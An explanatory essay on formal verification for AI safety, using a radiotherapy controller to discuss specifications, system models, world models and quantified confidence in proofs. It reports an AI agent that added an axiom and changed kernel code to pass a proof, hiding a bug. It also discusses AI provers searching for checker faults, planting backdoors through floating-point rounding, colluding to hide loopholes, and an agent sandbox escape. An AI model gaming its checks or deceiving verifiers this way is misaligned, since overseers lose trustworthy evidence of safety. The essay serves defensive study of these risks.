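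Omohundro answers that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. For example, software should not access memory outside its bounds, reveal private information or get stuck in a loop, and robots and cars should not crash into things or harm people. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already follow detailed written rules, which people could turn into a form computers can check. He agrees that choosing the rules is hard, and thinks this work should be one of humanity's main activities over the next decade.

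Omohundro's examples differ more than the word "coarse" suggests. A rule about memory concerns only the program, so engineers can state it exactly and reuse it for other programs. A rule that a car must not hit people requires a definition of a person in terms of what the car's sensors detect, which is as hard as defining a dog. Laboratory rules are detailed, but they are written for people who already know what a spill is. So he has a good answer for many faults in software, but not yet for harm in general. Somebody could also use the method to prove that a system obeys a harmful rule, such as that a plane will fly into any building its operator chooses.

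If an AI does write the specification, the hospital would want assurance that the draft captures what the hospital means by "safe". Proving this would require a formal statement of that meaning, which the hospital could have used as the specification if it had one. A second AI could write the statement, but then the hospital would need a reason to trust the second AI, and so on. More capable checkers don't help, because a proof can only connect one formal statement to another, not to an intention that nobody has written down.

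The regress can stop early if people can write a short statement themselves. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, distinguishes a property, which should always or never be true, from a full specification, which describes everything the system does. An AI could write a 300-page description of the controller's behaviour and prove that any controller matching it never fires at full power without the filter. The hospital would have to read only its own sentence about the beam and the definitions used in that sentence. This works for the filter because someone can write that sentence, but nobody has yet written one for "no harm to people".

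### Testing the statement

Besides reading a specification, people can test it on examples, as in the sorting table. The hospital's staff can help without knowing Lean, by collecting records of past treatments, including near misses, and marking each one as acceptable or not. A programmer then checks whether the specification classifies them the same way. If it allows a recorded accident, something is wrong with it. Testing on examples takes little effort and catches many mistakes, but, like program testing, it covers only situations that somebody has recorded or thought of.

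Another way to check a definition is to prove consequences that should follow if it is right. Mathlib includes proofs that its zeta function equals the familiar infinite series wherever mathematicians define the function by that series, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1, so a number theorist who reads those two theorems can skip the definition. For sorting, the corresponding theorem is that the specification allows only one output for each input. The hospital's specification has no such theorem, because many different controllers are safe, but the AI could still prove useful consequences, perhaps that the current stays below 0.05 amps whenever the sensor reads 0. If the AI had confused amps and milliamps in the definition of full power, it could not derive that limit from the specification.

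People can also look for flaws in the statement. If an AI can derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone, the theorem is vacuous. If the AI fails, the assumptions might still be contradictory. Asking for an example that meets all the assumptions is better, because one example shows that they are consistent. The hospital should ask for a run in which the filter is out, because another example could miss the case that matters. No such run would exist with the sensor that never reads 0.

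It can then ask a second AI to write the worst controller that still meets the specification. For the first sorting specification, this would be the program that returns an empty list. For the hospital, it might be a controller that never turns the beam on, or one that waits until the filter is in place and then leaves the beam on for an hour. An engineer can see what is wrong with these without reading any proof, and add the missing requirement. The second AI might overlook a loophole, or hide one if it is working with the first, so its failure to find one is only weak evidence that the specification has none.

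Independent restatement takes more work. Two people each write a formal version of the same English requirement without seeing the other's. An AI then tries to prove the two versions equivalent, and a checker checks the proof. If they aren't equivalent, the AI can look for a case that one version allows and the other forbids, such as the output 1, 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3. The two people then have to decide which version is right, which often means deciding what they wanted. But both could misread the English in the same way, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes when they worked separately.

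An easier variant is to give the formal statement to someone who hasn't seen the original, or to another AI, and ask for a translation back into English. Jones uses a similar check when he solves mathematical problems with AI. He prefers models that show their reasoning, because he can see how they interpreted his question and what they simplified. Their reasoning can expose an honest misunderstanding, but a deceptive AI could leave the important simplification out of the reasoning it shows.

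*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, written by researchers who work on secure program synthesis, predicts that much of the progress will come from better ways to draw out and validate specifications. A specification that includes the compiler, the chip or the physics of a reactor covers more of what can go wrong, but the paper warns that it may become so long that it is as hard to review as the code.

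None of these checks can reliably find a requirement that everyone has overlooked. Suppose the radiotherapy machine has two filters, a thick one for full power and a thin one for low power, and the sensor detects only that some filter is in the slot. If the engineers all think of "the filter" as one object, their examples, restatements and translations will probably all contain the same mistake. If somebody showed the specification to a technician who changes the filters every day, the technician might notice the mistake in the first sentence.

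## Does a proof about a model hold for the system we build?

The proof about the water tank assumed that an open valve lets in at most 5 litres a second. Suppose the water pressure rises and the valve lets in 7 litres a second. The controller measures 90 litres in the tank and keeps the valve open, as its program requires. After one second the level is 97 litres, and after two it is 104, so the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, and the specification is still the right one. The fault is in the system model, the mathematical description of the tank, valve and controller that the proof is about.

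The hospital's proof depends on a much larger model, which has to describe what each of the controller's instructions does, how the processor stores data, how quickly the sensor on the filter's lock responds, and what the beam does when the controller changes its current. An AI can prove what follows from this model, but not that the machine in the treatment room matches it.

### Fetzer's objection

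The philosopher James Fetzer made the best-known version of this point in 1988, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. His argument has four steps:

1. A proof shows that one statement follows from others.
2. One can treat a program as a text for an imaginary machine that obeys certain axioms by definition. People can prove what the program does on that machine.
3. People run programs on physical machines. Only observation can tell them whether the electrical signals in a chip really add two numbers when the program asks for it.
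4. A proof about a running program is therefore conditional. If the machine behaves as the axioms describe, the program meets its specification, but nobody can prove that the machine behaves that way.

Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance, even in principle. Ten computer scientists signed a letter that called the article irresponsible and dangerous. Calmer critics accepted most of his argument but said it wasn't new. An engineer who calculates how much load a bridge can carry also relies on measurements of the steel, and nobody concludes that the calculation is useless. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought part of the problem was publicity, because specialists knew the limits of verification better than the public did.

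Fetzer was right about the logic, but a proof still changes what people have to observe. Without a proof, the hospital needs evidence that this particular controller never fires the beam without the filter. A proof lets it rely instead on evidence that the chip carries out each kind of instruction as described in its manual, and that the sensor and beam behave as modeled. Millions of devices may use the same chip, so people have plenty of evidence about it. They have much less about the filter sensor if only one manufacturer uses it.

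Even a proof that extends down to a chip's design depends on assumptions about the physical chip. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes a project that extended verification from application code to chip design. Lean's kernel checked the first link, from the specification to the design files that Lean produced. Other programs compared the later circuit descriptions with one another, because no general tool existed for importing them into Lean. The project's rules require each unproved assumption to appear in the theorem's statement, marked either as something to prove later or as a matter for another discipline, such as semiconductor physics. Fetzer's gap remains in the assumptions left to other disciplines, but readers can see them in the theorem's statement.

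### Where verified software has failed

seL4 is an operating system core that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. Its developers publish a list of what the proofs assume, including that the hardware, the startup code and some hand-written machine instructions are correct. The verified version runs on a single processor core, according to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). Its proofs also leave out direct memory access, which lets a disk or network card write to memory without going through the processor. If a faulty device overwrote seL4's own data in this way, the proof would still be valid, but it would not describe what the system did next.

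CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it and other compilers on randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers, including a few in CompCert. Some of CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end, the part that reads the source code. Another came from its model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction had room for a 16-bit number no larger than 32,767, but the model omitted this limit. The verified compiler could therefore produce an instruction that the real processor could not represent.

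After the developers fixed these faults, the Utah group spent about six years of processor time without getting CompCert to produce wrong code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found the same pattern in later reports. None of the known problems was in the verified parts, and most were in the final step, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. The paper therefore recommends checking CompCert's description of assembly language against real processors as the best way to increase trust in the compiler.

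In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent when messages go missing or a computer crashes. Eleven bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one system, the network could deliver the same message twice, but the proof depended on that never happening. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) points out that none of the bugs was in the protocols as originally described.

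These studies support the proofs, because the verified parts held up far better than the code around them. They also show attackers that the surrounding code is the better place to look for flaws. In the hospital's system, the equivalent of the thin connecting layer is the code that converts a voltage from the filter sensor into "in place" or "out". If that code is wrong, the verified controller will follow its rules correctly but act on false information about the filter.

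### A verified zip program under attack

AI-written software shows a similar pattern. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a new version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend-long attack on lean-zip by another agent, Anthropic's Claude. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up if it knew the code was verified.

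Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software huge numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory fault in the verified code, but Claude found two faults elsewhere.

One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. An archive records the size of its contents, so a 156-byte file can list a size of several billion gigabytes. Lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the real size of the file.

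The other was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, using the extra space for bookkeeping. It kept the total in a 64-bit number, which returns to 0 after 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. If a program asked for *n* = 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the total came out as 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, but the program could still read in the whole file, which could overwrite whatever came next in memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this fault. Proofs about lean-zip could not have revealed it, because in Lean's logic creating one array can't damage another.

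The 105 million runs are weaker evidence than they appear. Some of them tested the unverified archive reader, and fuzzers mostly detect crashes, not wrong answers. Lean also prevents many memory faults in unverified programs, so the clean result may be due as much to the language as to the theorems. But both faults were outside the proofs, as we would expect from the earlier studies.

### An operating system verified by AI agents

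Kaashoek and Zeldovich, at MIT, tried to rely on fewer assumptions. They proved theorems about the exact bytes that the processor runs for xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. They used the official model of RISC-V processors, written in a language called Sail, and added their own models of shared memory, disks, the console and power failures. For example, they proved that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can then output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, regardless of the order in which its eight processor cores act.

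AI agents running in Claude Code wrote about 1.27 million lines of definitions and proofs for an operating system kernel of 6,657 lines (the system's core, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions. The two researchers planned the approach and typed 6,058 prompts, but they did not inspect the proofs, because Rocq checked them. They still had to watch the agents. One agent, stuck on a proof, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed.

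The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a text-search program. One had gone unnoticed because the test machine differed from the official standard. RISC-V processors can record which parts of memory a program has used, or they can interrupt the kernel and let it do so. Under the standard, they start in the second mode, but xv6 had no code to handle those interruptions. People had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer and starts in the first mode, so their tests missed the bug that the model revealed.

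The official processor model had a bug too. One core could delete an entry from the table that tells programs where their memory is, and another core could then write to that entry without checking that it was still valid, which restored the deleted entry. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found this when they could not prove that the table stayed correct. The model's developers agreed it was a bug. After the correction, the agents needed about 11 hours to update the proofs.

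A failed proof exposes only the errors in a model that make the theorem harder to prove. Here, the theorem was unprovable because the modelled processor could do something harmful that it should not have been able to do. If the model had instead left out something harmful that real processors do, the proof would have been easier, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the error.

The model of a power failure had an error of this second kind. The theorem about crashes assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, not the disk as the crash had left it. The theorem was therefore worthless, although Rocq had accepted its proof. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They found out near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to file away the finished work and it replied that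 one part was not finished.

They have since corrected the theorem, but anyone who wants to rely on the result still has a lot to read. The statement about the console depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and 21,212 lines of the processor model. Together, these are about a fiftieth as long as what the agents wrote, but nearly four times as long as the kernel. Other people also use the processor model, so they may find its faults. The theorem only limits what the system may print. A computer that printed nothing would satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran xv6 to check that it responded.

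### Testing the model against the machine

People can test a model, just as they can test a program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short programs and ran them on QEMU, and where possible on a physical RISC-V board and a simulation of another chip. For each result they observed, they had to prove that their model allowed it. They found 35 discrepancies, many of them harmless. Three examples show what can happen to such a discrepancy:

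| Part of the computer | What the model did | What QEMU did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Carried out requests in the order they arrived | Sometimes changed the order | The researchers changed the model and revised the proof |
| Shared memory | Gave every core the latest value | Sometimes gave a core an older value | The researchers changed the model |
| Store of recent memory addresses | Discarded an entry to make room for another | Kept the entry | The difference remains |

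Unlike QEMU, the physical board also kept running a program's old instructions after the program changed them, until the program triggered a reload. The current model allows both behaviours, so the theorems cover both.

In another method, called trace validation, developers record what the running program does and have a computer check that the model allows the same sequence of events. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes its use on software that lets several organisations share a trusted record of transactions. Before they used trace validation, the developers had found safety violations that existed only in the model, and the program had bugs that no check of the model could reveal. They then added the comparison to their automatic tests.

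The hospital could do the same with its treatment records. If the model assumes the filter sensor responds within 50 milliseconds and the records include a response that took 60, the model is wrong, and the proof doesn't apply to the machine. Even if every recorded response is within 50 milliseconds, a later one could be slower. Testing the model is still worthwhile because one well-tested model can support proofs about many programs.

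An attacker will look for things a system can do that its model leaves out. Kang and Kim argue that even a valid proof about a model of the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 would not have covered the sandbox as deployed.

### Neural networks and rounding

Engineers sometimes prove properties of neural networks, for example that no small change to a certain picture will change the network's answer. Many tools for writing these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round every result to fit.

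Suppose a network monitors the radiotherapy machine through a camera and outputs 1 if the filter is missing and 0 if it is in place. Its last two steps add 16,777,216 to the answer and then subtract 16,777,216. With real numbers these steps change nothing, so we could prove that the network reports a missing filter. But 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent 16,777,217, so the computer rounds it down to 16,777,216. After the subtraction the answer is 0, so the network always reports that the filter is in place.

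In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this difference to find pictures that networks misclassified, although a verification tool had certified that no such pictures existed. Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed that someone could also use the difference to build a network with a hidden trigger that such a tool would miss. An AI that supplied both the network and the proof could do the same.

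A tool can avoid the problem by modelling floating-point arithmetic exactly or by proving a limit on the total rounding error. This takes more work, partly because the order in which numbers are added affects the rounding, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders. The proof has to cover every order the hardware might use. Engineers can still close this gap because floating-point arithmetic has an exact published standard, whereas no comparable standard describes how patients and hospital staff behave.

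### World models

A proof that an AI system won't hurt anyone needs a model of the people and things it affects. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this a world model. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors, and the proposal develops their earlier one. It has three parts: a specification of which effects are acceptable, a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if people could build them. The examples from the hospital are illustrations:

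| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | A controller trained on past treatments |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody understands | A neural network that predicts how patients respond |
| 2 | Causal models that an AI has learned, which people test against models of their own | An AI's theories of tissue damage, compared with published ones |
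| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A model of tissue damage that radiologists have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models proved to be accurate simplifications of the laws of physics | A model of the beam derived from the physics of electrons |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | "Never send the command for full power unless the last sensor reading was 'in place'" |

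Level 5 provides the most safety but allows only modest specifications. The example holds whatever the world is like, because it concerns only the controller's inputs and outputs. For the same reason, it doesn't guarantee that the filter is in place when the sensor signals that it is. One system can combine levels, with a strict model of its electronics and a looser one of the people around it.

No world model of a hospital will be exact, so its users need a limit on how often it is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model. Then it will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

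(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the radiotherapy machine takes one step a second, an eight-hour day has 28,800 steps. With ε at one in a million, the formula guarantees about a 97% chance of a safe day. The guaranteed chance falls to 56% over 20 working days and to below 0.1% over a year of 250 working days. The machine may be much safer than this, because most errors in the model would hurt nobody, but the proof no longer establishes that it is safe.

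To guarantee 99.9% for a single day, ε would have to be about one in 29 million. Showing this by observation alone, with the usual 95% confidence, would take about 86 million steps without an error, or 1,000 days of continuous operation. Those steps would also have to resemble the ones the machine will take in future. An AI that chooses its own actions may act differently from before, and if it searches for plans that look good in the model, it will tend to choose ones whose results the model overestimates.

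*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through what the system observes, what it remembers, how it carries out its plans and how it learns from the results. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should keep refining a simplified model that a computer can analyse formally, and detect when the world departs from it. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models whose error they could measure. Measuring the error is a start on bounding ε, but a measurement covers only the conditions in which it was made.

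Engineers can often avoid estimating a probability by making the model allow for more possibilities. The water tank model allowed people to draw off any amount of water, so the engineers didn't have to predict how much they would use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, by listing what people might do and proving the system safe for all of it. The same method would have prevented the overflow. If the engineers had allowed for an inflow of 8 litres a second instead of 5, the controller would have opened the valve only when the tank held 84 litres or less, which would have left room for a surge of 7 litres a second.

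The drawback is that the system can do less. The tank would hold less water on average, and if the model put no limit on the inflow, the only safe controller would be one that never opened the valve. Likewise, a model of patients that allowed every possible reaction to radiation would rule out every treatment.

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple to develop this approach. The plan was to create mathematical languages for world models and specifications, train AI to produce solutions with proofs, and test those solutions in areas such as electricity grids. Engineers already have good models of electricity grids, so success there would not show that anyone can model a patient or a society.

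### Can people model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that we can't trust proofs about the threats from AI that people worry about most. He did not dispute proofs about software. But a proof is about symbols, he argued, and whether a new DNA sequence will make people ill depends on biology that nobody can write down as a set of rules. Even with perfect rules, a prediction needs accurate data about the starting state, such as the condition of a patient's cells, and nobody can collect enough of it. Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time, since an AI able to model biology that well would already be dangerous.

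Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They make three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one.
- An AI can carry out a complicated plan to harm people only if it can predict the results. If the world is predictable enough for that, people can build a good enough model too.
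- Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. A world model puts these beliefs where people can examine them.

The first reply works only if the model's estimate of its own uncertainty is right, which is the problem of bounding ε again. The second reply is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a defender has to rule out every plan that could. The third reply is correct, but explicit assumptions can still be too uncertain to support a useful guarantee.

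Omohundro thinks that critics such as Dickson misunderstand the proposal. He wants people to design systems whose safety they can prove, and doesn't claim that they can prove any safety property they choose. A system's safety should therefore not depend on any part that is hard to predict. For example, if nobody can tell how long a calculation will take, the designers can set a time limit and have the system take a safe action when time runs out.

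He also agrees that no proof can prevent physical failures. Engineers can put a limit on how likely these failures are, design the system so that a failure does little damage, and make it hard for an attacker to cause one. Where a physical theory rests on an unproved assumption, he would add the assumption as an axiom, as physicists do in practice. He admits this is risky against an AI that could control matter precisely enough to break the assumption, though he thinks that unlikely.

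This approach suits the radiotherapy machine. The manufacturer could wire the beam's power supply through a switch that only the filter can close. Preventing the accident would then depend on a model of one switch and its wiring, which engineers can inspect, instead of on the sensor, the processor and 40,000 instructions. The switch could still stick, but the manufacturer can measure how often that happens and fit a second switch.

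The system in Dickson's DNA example is harder to redesign. A laboratory could install a machine that provably makes only sequences on an approved list, so that nobody has to predict what an unknown sequence would do. But somebody still has to decide which sequences are safe enough to approve, and for a new medicine that depends on the biology that Dickson says nobody can model.

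## How confident should an accepted proof make us?

Even after a checker has accepted the proof that the hospital's beam cannot fire without the filter, the hospital has to allow for some chance that it will. The axioms, the checker, the specification or the system model might be wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for doing so. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

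P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*),

where P(*X* | *A*) is the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound. A safety report normally gives only that number. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times what the report claims. If the report had claimed one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

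*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once put the risk of a particle collider creating a dangerous black hole at less than 10<sup>−40</sup>, but nobody can be that sure of an argument. A formal proof goes further and sets P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the bad outcome if the argument is sound, to zero. All the remaining risk then comes from the chance that something is wrong with the argument.

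Expert-reviewed arguments go wrong fairly often. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. One particle collider ran for five years on a safety report that treated the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions like its own are harmless. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that if such collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

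Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into flaws of theory, model and calculation. A proof checker mainly removes errors of calculation. One collider argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. With a checker, the doubt no longer grows with the number of steps.

### The probability that software is perfect

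Regulators often set numerical limits on failures. For airliners, the limit on catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. A proof is either accepted or not, so it doesn't give a failure rate to compare with such a limit. The computer scientist Bev Littlewood suggested assigning a probability to the claim that a program is perfect. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) defines perfect software as software that will never suffer a critical failure, however long people use it. Software with a valid proof may still be imperfect, because its specification may be wrong.

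An assessor can cautiously assume that imperfect software fails every time, even though it might fail only rarely. The chance of failure on any one occasion is then no greater than the chance that the software is imperfect.

In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) suggested that a careful assessor of verified software might put the chance of mistakes in the formal statements at one in 10,000, of gaps in what the proof covers at one in 10,000, and of faults in the verification tools at one in 100,000. He based this ranking on personal experience and was thinking of small, simple programs. The hospital's software has 40,000 instructions, and its proof comes from an AI the hospital doesn't trust, so the hospital should start with much larger doubts.

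The idea is most useful when a simple device backs up a complicated one. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has a software protection system of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hard-wired one, and either can shut down the reactor. The hospital could add a circuit that cuts the beam whenever the filter is not in place. Suppose the controller fails one in every 1,000 times it is needed to prevent the accident, and the circuit has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most one in 100,000.

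The assessor can multiply the two numbers here because one is a failure rate and the other is the chance that the circuit has any fault at all. The assessor can't simply multiply two failure rates, because the same difficult case may make both devices fail, as it may with two checkers. The assessor must also add an allowance for causes of failure that the two devices share, such as a broken sensor. Littlewood and Rushby use one in 100,000, which brings the total to about two in 100,000. If the same AI designed the controller and the circuit, it could plant matching faults in them, so the hospital would have to add far more.

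### Combining the proof with other evidence

Engineers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a document that divides the claim "this system is safe" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The hospital's proof supports the claim that the modelled controller meets its specification. Treatment records might support the claim that the model fits the machine, and a technician's review might support the claim that the specification is right. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal methods alongside tests, comparisons with other systems, and studies of how a model works internally. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method for writing such cases in which writers search for "defeaters", reasons why the case might be wrong, and record their answers.

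If the conclusion needs every smaller claim to be true, the doubt about it is at most the sum of the doubts about those claims, even if the doubts are related. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied this rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) to part of an argument that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in a conclusion that needed seven claims to be true, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each claim.

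Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend adding doubts as a general method. Adding doubts makes a large argument look weak however good it is, and it doesn't raise confidence when two different kinds of evidence support the same claim. But the method suits the four conditions behind the hospital's proof, because all of them must hold and none can make up for another.

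### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the hospital begins with these doubts:

- There is a one in a million chance that the axioms are contradictory.
- There is a one in 1,000 chance that the checker has accepted an invalid proof.
- There is a 2% chance that the specification is wrong, although people have already read it once.
- There is a 5% chance that the system model leaves out something the machine can do.

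The chance that the checker's code contains a bug is much higher than the one in 1,000 given for the checker. *Accepted proofs* (2023) cites Thomas Hales's estimate that even very careful programmers leave about one bug in 10,000 lines. At that rate, half of all 5,000-line checkers would have a bug if none had more than one. The hospital's doubt can be smaller than that because most bugs would not affect this particular proof, at least if nobody was looking for bugs to exploit.

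The four doubts add up to about 7.1%, so the hospital can be at least 92.9% confident that all the conditions hold. It can then try to reduce each doubt. Suppose the chance of a fault is *p*, and a check would catch a fraction *d* of such faults. If the check finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Possible fault | Doubt at first | Further check | Faults it would catch | Doubt if it finds nothing |
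|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms | 0.0001% | None | None | 0.0001% |
| Checker | 0.1% | Run a separately written checker | 90% | 0.01% |
| Specification | 2% | Have new people reread the statement and test it on examples | 75% | 0.51% |
| System model | 5% | Compare the model with the machine in use | 80% | 1.04% |
| Total, at most | 7.1% | | | 1.56% |

Field testing reduces the total doubt most because it addresses the largest source of doubt. Being certain about both the axioms and the checker would reduce the original total only from 7.1% to 7.0%.

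However, field testing also takes the most work. Suppose that setting up the second checker takes two hours, rereading the statement takes ten and field testing takes 200. An hour of rereading then removes about 0.15 percentage points of doubt, compared with 0.045 for the second checker and 0.02 for field testing. So the hospital should reread the statement first. It should still run the second checker, which takes only two hours, and then put most of its work into the model.

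This order would change if the doubt about the checker were greater than about one in 300, because the second checker would then remove more doubt per hour than rereading. Doubt that large could easily be justified if an AI had searched for faults in the checker.

The 7.1% is also not the chance that the machine is dangerous, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For instance, the model might give the wrong response time for a sensor that has nothing to do with the filter. If one flaw in ten let the machine reach the forbidden state, the formula at the start of this section would put the chance of a dangerous machine at about 0.7% before the checks and 0.16% after them. The hospital shouldn't assume one in ten with a hostile AI, because such an AI would probably work to get an invalid proof accepted only if it had no valid one.

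### What field testing can and can't add

*Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, studies how the probability of perfection should change as software runs without failing. The change depends on how often imperfect software would fail. Suppose a wrong model would produce a visible discrepancy in one treatment out of 1,000. After 3,000 treatments without a discrepancy, the hospital's 5% doubt would fall to about 0.3%. But if a wrong model would produce a discrepancy in only one treatment out of a million, the same 3,000 treatments would leave the doubt at almost exactly 5%.

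When a test fails, the manufacturer will want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a more cautious method from Littlewood and Wright, which keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair made no difference. If the machine reaches the forbidden state even once, any claim that it is perfect is false. The hospital also has to find out which of the four conditions failed, because the same mistake may affect other proofs.

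### When the prover searches for anything that passes

Bayes' rule shows how much an acceptance is worth:

P(safe | accepted) / P(unsafe | accepted) = [P(safe) / P(unsafe)] × [P(accepted | safe) / P(accepted | unsafe)].

The last fraction is how often the checker would accept a proof for a safe controller, divided by how often it would accept one for an unsafe controller. The larger the fraction, the more an acceptance should raise the hospital's confidence that the controller is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the logarithm of such a ratio as a measure of how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one.

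Suppose half of the controllers an AI writes are safe, and it finds a valid proof for 80% of those. No valid proof exists for an unsafe controller, but each text the AI tries has a one in a million chance of triggering a fault in the checker. The hospital sees only the text that passed. The table shows how the number of attempts changes how confident the hospital should be that the controller is safe, if everything else stays the same.

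| Attempts the AI may make | Chance that an unsafe controller gets an accepted "proof" | Chance that an accepted controller is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 44% |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 56% |

In the last row, acceptance makes the hospital slightly less confident than before that the controller is safe, because almost every unsafe controller passes while a fifth of the safe ones fail. The checker is the same in every row. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile, because training that rewards only acceptance produces the same kind of search.

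*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) gives some evidence of proofs like these, though its test for accepting them was weaker than a kernel's. Vamshi and Yang had AI models attempt competition problems in Lean and accepted proofs that compiled without a visible `sorry`. An axiom audit then found that some of one model's accepted proofs depended on a hidden gap, which came from a known fault in an old version of Lean, not from its kernel. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 proofs found by simple repeated sampling and 11 found by a guided search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19 respectively. Vamshi and Yang don't claim that the guided search caused the difference.

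If an AI also writes the specification, an accepted proof can mislead us even when the checker works correctly, because the AI can choose a weak or vacuous statement to prove, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns.

The hospital can recover much of the lost evidence by keeping one checker away from the AI, because the AI can't select for faults in a checker it has never run. If the hidden checker rejects 999 of every 1,000 false proofs that passed the first one, the 56% in the last row of the table falls to about 0.1%. This works only while the checker stays hidden. If the manufacturer can resubmit a proof after every rejection, the AI can use the rejections to find faults in the hidden checker too, so the hospital should limit resubmissions and ask the manufacturer to explain each rejection.

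### Better than what?

A checked proof that leaves 7% doubt may sound disappointing, but the hospital has to compare it with the other evidence it could get.

Testing uses the real machine, so it doesn't depend on the system model. If 30,000 realistic tests produce no failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the machine fails in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. Rushby considers this about the lowest rate testing can establish in practice. He cites a calculation that testing software to the standard for airliners could take 114,000 years. Even a very low failure rate in random tests offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

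Expert reviewers can notice a wrong specification or a missing part of the model, but they can't go through ten million steps.

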